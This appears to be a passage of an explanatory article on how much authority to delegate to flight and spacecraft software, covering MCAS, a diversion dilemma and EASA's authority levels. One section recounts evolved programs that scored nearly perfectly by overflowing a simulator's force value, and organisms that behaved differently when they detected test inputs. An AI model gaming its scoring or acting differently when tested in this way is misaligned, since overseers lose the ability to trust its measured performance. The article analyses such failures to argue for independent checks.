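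| FALCON: trial, wind tunnel, learned | Flap movements | Researchers | Fractions of a second | None reported | None needed in a tunnel | One irregular wake |
| ACAS Xu networks: research, learned | Turn advisories | Engineers, through penalties | Seconds | The original table | Remote pilot | Proofs of some properties, counterexamples to others |
| X-62A agents: trial, onboard, learned | Flight-path commands | Test team | About a second at the closest pass | Safety pilots, conventional limits | Pilot takes over | 21 flights in the first reported series |
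| Daedalean landing camera: trial, onboard, learned | Approach guidance | Pilot | Seconds | Image monitors, the pilot's own view | Guidance disappears, pilot continues | Flight tests on uncertified hardware |
| AutoNav: in service, onboard, conventional | Next few metres of path | Rover planners | As long as needed | Clearance check | Stop | Most of 45 kilometres on Mars |
| Claude's rover routes: trial, ground, learned | Draft waypoints | Scientists and engineers | Before the drive | Simulation, engineers, AutoNav | Discard the draft | Two drives |
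| InnoCube: trial, onboard, learned | Wheel torques | Operators | One second | Safety Cage | Drift without commands | Tests of up to 15 minutes |
| Dynamic targeting: trial, onboard, partly learned | Camera angle | Scientists and engineers | 60 to 90 seconds | Angles calculated beforehand | No photograph | First tests in 2025 |
| Autonomous Sciencecraft: retired, onboard, mostly conventional | New observations | Scientists, through a list | Tens of minutes | Separate safety limits | The satellite's own fault protection | In service 2004–2017 |

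A team with a good record in one of these rows may want to let its software choose the goal as well. Whether the record supports that depends on how the original task could be checked.

### A target from outside

A controller receives its target from outside, and its error can be measured against that target. Hobbs and colleagues describe spacecraft control as a stack of layers. An operator states an intent, a mission planner turns it into tasks, and lower layers turn the tasks into waypoints, then attitudes, then wheel speeds. Each lower layer gets its target from the one above. For example, InnoCube's network could be judged by whether it came within 1 degree of its target attitude. But the operator's intent is at the top of the stack, so there is no higher target to judge it against.

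Training raises a score, which is only a stand-in for what the engineers want. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) scored many programs, combined parts of the best ones and added random changes. The programs had to brake an aircraft that had caught a cable on a runway, by setting the brake pressure every 10 metres. The aircraft weighed 4 to 25 tonnes and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. It had to stop within 335 metres without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g or overloading the cable or the airframe. Stopping from 100 metres per second takes an average deceleration of at least 100²/(2 × 335) = 14.9 metres per second squared, or 1.5 g, so at that speed a program had to brake hard while staying within the limits.

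A simulator calculated the forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot and gave penalty points, with zero as a perfect score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recounts that nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs commanded a force so large that the number overflowed, just as a 16-bit counter, which can hold values up to 65,535, returns to zero when one more is added. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero, although the same command could have wrecked the aircraft on a real runway.

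The anecdote is set on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt's paper describes a runway system. Even the best of the paper's 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 tests. Feldt does warn that the scoring software is a "single point of failure", because every program depends on it.

A control program can be badly wrong while its measured error is zero, but engineers can check it against something other than its score. The heaviest test cases involved 88 million joules of kinetic energy, and an aircraft can't lose that much energy without a force acting on it. A simple energy calculation or a second simulator would have exposed the fault. Somebody still has to think of the check, and the check itself can fail. In another anecdote from the collection, digital organisms evolved to stop reproducing whenever they received the inputs used in an isolated test, so the test no longer measured how fast they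 reproduced elsewhere. Even so, physics gives engineers an independent standard for judging how a program brakes an aircraft, but not for deciding whether the flight should have continued.

### What MCAS shows about limits and backups

Engineers can often limit the inputs a controller receives and the commands it may give. Its mistakes usually appear within seconds, and a simpler controller can then take over. Even so, a narrow control function on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people in total.

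The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software with no learned part. It was meant to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall. When the angle of attack was too high, it lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor activated it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, for a military tanker. The FAA's review summary (2020) describes the redesigned airliner version.

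| | 737 MAX before the crashes | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | One | At least two | Two, with protection against a false reading |
| Commands | Could repeat five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | One per activation | One per high-angle event |
| Strength | Up to 2.5 degrees per command, wherever the stabiliser already was | Limited | Stops while the pilot still has enough elevator control |
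| Pilot's response | Emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Pull back on the stick | Basic piloting techniques |

Repetition made the false reading far more dangerous. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Each command could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6 degrees in Boeing's original design. If a pilot's brief trim input undid 1 degree of each command, three rounds would leave the stabiliser 4.5 degrees out of place.

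MCAS had a narrow job and an input that engineers could have checked, but Boeing did not make full use of either advantage. In December 2015, one of its engineers asked whether a single sensor failure could affect the system. The crews could also see the nose going down, but noticing an error quickly helps only if someone or something can act on it in time. In Boeing's tests, pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but a reaction slower than ten seconds proved catastrophic.

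Control errors can therefore kill much sooner than most mission errors, and a regulator might reasonably demand stricter evidence for a fast controller than for a slow route adviser. But how soon an error does harm does not determine how well engineers can check for it. Once engineers understood MCAS's faults, they could compare two sensors, cap the command and prevent repeated activation. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* emphasises how little had to change to make a false activation harmless. If the two sensors disagree, MCAS shuts down, and the aircraft can fly without it.

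The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the redesign and found an extremely remote computer failure that would have required a prompt response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and shuts down faulty stabiliser commands. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

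### A storm, low fuel and a sick passenger

Suppose a passenger collapses on an airliner with a storm ahead. The aircraft has 4,000 kilograms of fuel, burns 40 kilograms a minute, and must land with at least 1,200 kilograms, enough for another half hour of flight. A doctor on board suspects either internal bleeding or a heart attack. The nearest airport has a clinic that can treat bleeding, while a city further away has a specialist heart unit.

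| Option | Minutes to landing | Fuel left (kg) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original destination, around the storm | 65 | 1,400 | Only five minutes of spare fuel |
| City airport | 40 | 2,400 | Late treatment for bleeding |
| Nearest airport | 20 | 3,200 | Strong crosswind, no heart unit |

Software can calculate the times and fuel, find a route around the storm to each airport, and fly whichever route the captain selects. Choosing which airport to use falls outside both control and planning.

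The original destination is a poor choice, but the other two are harder to separate. Suppose that at the nearest airport the passenger has a 10 percent chance of dying from bleeding or 20 percent from a heart attack, and that at the city airport the figures are reversed. The crosswind also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill 50 people, or 0.005 expected deaths. If p is the probability of a heart attack, the expected deaths are:

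nearest airport: 0.1(1 − p) + 0.2p + 0.005 = 0.105 + 0.1p

city airport: 0.2(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.2 − 0.1p

The city is better if the chance of a heart attack, p, is above 47.5 percent. But a captain may think it wrong to expose healthy passengers to extra risk for a stranger's sake. If the captain gives a death in a landing accident ten times the weight, the threshold falls to 25 percent. If a doctor puts p at 35 percent, the first weighting favours the nearest airport and the second favours the city, even though the fuel, the weather and the medical estimate are the same.

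The autopilot will fly accurately to either airport, even if it is the wrong one. The fuel gauges will be correct and no warning will sound. Even if the passenger dies, nobody will know what would have happened at the other airport, just as nobody measures the turbulence in air that a crew avoided.

An airline could choose the weights in advance and turn the problem into a calculation. This is often sensible, because people can debate a rule more carefully in an office than in a cockpit. But the people who write the rule are then making the mission decision, and they can't foresee everything. The city's runway might close, the doctor might have a third diagnosis, or a second passenger might fall ill. Twenty such yes-or-no circumstances make more than a million combinations, and the list may be incomplete.

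A backup is also harder to define. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery system, which prevents a particular violation but can't do the controller's job, from a reversionary system, which hands over to a different controller that can complete the mission. A collision-avoidance manoeuvre is an example of recovery. For the diversion, the simplest backup rule, "land at the nearest airport", is one of the disputed options, and the aircraft, unlike a rover, can't stop and wait.

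### Evidence about one task does not count for another

Suppose an autopilot has flown 10,000 diversions to airports that captains chose, with no serious control error. If the flights are representative and independent, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate of such errors on flights like these is below about 3 in 10,000. But the flights provide no evidence of how well the autopilot would choose an airport, because the captains made every choice.

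Developers could collect separate evidence by giving the software records of past diversions and comparing its choices with those of experienced captains. This would reveal gross mistakes, such as choosing an airport beyond the aircraft's range. The comparison would be less informative on close calls, because agreeing with captains does not prove a choice is right. If captains split 60 to 40 on a case, even the more popular answer disagrees with 40 percent of them.

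Some mission choices are much easier to test. Scientists can look at a photograph to check whether the Autonomous Sciencecraft was right to reject it as cloudy, and a mistake loses one image. Software could therefore be given authority over a mission choice, but this would require evidence of how well it makes that choice in conditions like those it will face.

Good evidence that a program makes the right mission choices isn't enough to certify it for control. A program might always choose the right airport and still be unable to land there in a crosswind. Similarly, Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety monitor that can change only a spacecraft's waypoints can't directly enforce limits on torque or speed.

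### Cases that straddle the line

A collision-avoidance program interrupts the planned route, usually for less than a minute, and its task in flight is narrow enough to resemble control. But its engineers traded one goal against another before the flight, when they set the penalties for collisions and needless alerts. The Überlingen collision was partly a problem of authority, because better prediction of the aircraft's paths would not by itself have told the crew whether to obey the system or the controller.

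The satellite network that gave up its assigned direction to keep its sensor away from the Sun is another mixed case. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which a system must never break, from soft ones, which it may break when there is no alternative. Once people have ranked the constraints, software can apply the ranking and engineers can test whether it does, but in the diversion example people disagree about the ranking itself.

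Air combat mixes the layers more thoroughly. An agent on the X-62A turned to gain a better position, which involves control and short-range planning, but it could also have to weigh a chance to attack against the risk to its own aircraft. People chose the opponent and the rules in the tests, so winning would be evidence of skill at manoeuvring but would not show whether an agent could tell a hostile aircraft from a civilian one, or judge when a target was worth the loss of the jet.

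### When the person in charge cannot really decide

If people always follow a program's advice, the program is in effect making the decisions. If a program recommends the wrong airport once in 50 diversions and the captain catches nine out of ten of those mistakes, the aircraft diverts to the wrong airport once in 500 diversions. If the captain accepts every recommendation, the rate is once in 50, the same as if the program had full authority.

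The maker of FOR-DEC AI, the cockpit decision aid, intends the crew to be able to trace its reasoning, according to Ryan. This could help a captain find a mistake, but only if the captain has time to follow the reasoning and independent information to compare it with. If the program's fuel estimate is wrong and the captain has no other estimate, a clear explanation may make the wrong recommendation more convincing. EASA likewise expects a software tool to be qualified if people rely on its output for safety without independently checking it.

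Distance can remove human control, just as blind acceptance can. Ingenuity's operators could decide whether and where it should fly, but its last flight was over before any signal from it could have reached Earth, so even a person formally in charge could not have responded to events during the flight.

The 737 MAX crews were on board, but they had little time and lacked important information. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme managers approved the stronger MCAS. The same day, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that the official who agreed did not know about the redesign, but it could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly disclosed the system to regulators and customers. The design still relied on crews to counter a function their manual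 did not explain.

### Permission in grades

In the World Economic Forum article of 30 September 2026, Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the right to make it. A person may be formally responsible for an outcome without the time, information or technical means to change it, as on Mars or in the 737 MAX.

Yi proposes giving software different levels of authority for different decisions. It could make some decisions alone, but a person would have to confirm others. In an emergency, the software could act first and people would review the decision afterwards. In the diversion example, the software might adjust the route around the storm by itself but need the captain's approval to change the destination. If the crew were incapacitated, it could choose from airports the airline had approved in advance.

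Such a scheme must account for how long a decision remains reversible. The route to the original destination leaves 200 kilograms of fuel beyond the required reserve. If the aircraft turned directly away and then came back, each minute of flying away would use about 80 kilograms, including the return. After two and a half minutes, the crew could no longer reach the original destination with the reserve intact. A rule that let software turn first and ask for approval within five minutes would, in practice, let the software make the final decision.

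Yi adds five conditions for any delegated decision:

| Condition | What it would mean for a diversion program |
|---|---|
| Authority | It has legal and operational permission to change the destination |
| Assurance | Tests cover its choice of airport as well as its flying |
| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct its information, options, choice and any handover |
| Adaptability | Operators reconsider its permission if the weather, data, software or available services change |
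| Answerability | A named person or organisation can explain and correct what it did |

The framework is a proposal with no legal force. Its weakest point is that a complete record and an answerable company would not improve a bad choice of airport. Its most useful requirement is that people know who set the program's priorities, who approved them and who could change them. In the example, people would know who decided to count some deaths ten times as heavily as others.

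There is a serious case for delegating more. Hobbs and colleagues point out that large satellite constellations, spacecraft that work close together and long signal delays make human approval slow or impractical. Yi accepts that approving every decision by hand could itself create safety risks. MCAS also supports part of this case, because the FAA concluded that safety should not depend on a fast human response.

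Withholding authority also has consequences. Yi imagines an air taxi that meets a thunderstorm above a city as its communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters its corridor. If the software has no permission to change the route, the taxi may fly on towards the storm, and the people who withheld permission have in effect chosen that outcome. This is a good argument for giving software a specific, thoroughly tested emergency power, such as landing at one of several approved sites. It is a much weaker argument for letting the software choose any destination, because tests could cover only a much smaller share of the possible choices.

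### Why EASA's levels do not draw the line

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as classifying AI systems by their level of authority, but authority in this sense mainly describes what the human user can still check or stop. The levels do not separately grade whether the system holds a path, plans one or chooses where to go.

The two scales can even point in opposite directions. Software that recommends a new destination is Level 1B, because the captain decides. A learned gust controller that reacts in under half a second leaves the pilot no time to check each movement, so it could arguably belong at a higher level, although it never affects the destination. A fuller classification would need both scales:

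| | A person acts on it or approves it first | A person can stop it | Nobody can intervene in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Pilot flies a collision advisory | Agent flies the X-62A with a safety pilot | Gust controller moves the ailerons |
| Planning | Engineers review Claude's waypoints | Software reroutes around a storm while the crew watches | AutoNav picks a path on Mars |
| Mission decision | Captain considers a recommended diversion | Software chooses to go around while the pilot monitors it | Air taxi diverts after losing its link |

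EASA's levels roughly follow the columns. Systems further to the right need better monitors and fallbacks, because people can do less to correct a mistake. Systems further down need evidence about different choices, and agreement on who may set the priorities. EASA's separate assessment of safety effects doesn't distinguish between the rows either, since a bad landing manoeuvre and a bad choice of airport can both be catastrophic.

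The distinction matters more as people move further from the aircraft. The latest draft of EASA's guidance extends to operations in which the user may be remote or absent. For these operations, the agency's September paper suggests better questions than the level alone does. It says regulators should ask what decision or action a system may influence, whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible under advanced automation. For an air taxi, a regulator could ask these questions separately about keeping the vehicle level, finding a route and choosing where to land.
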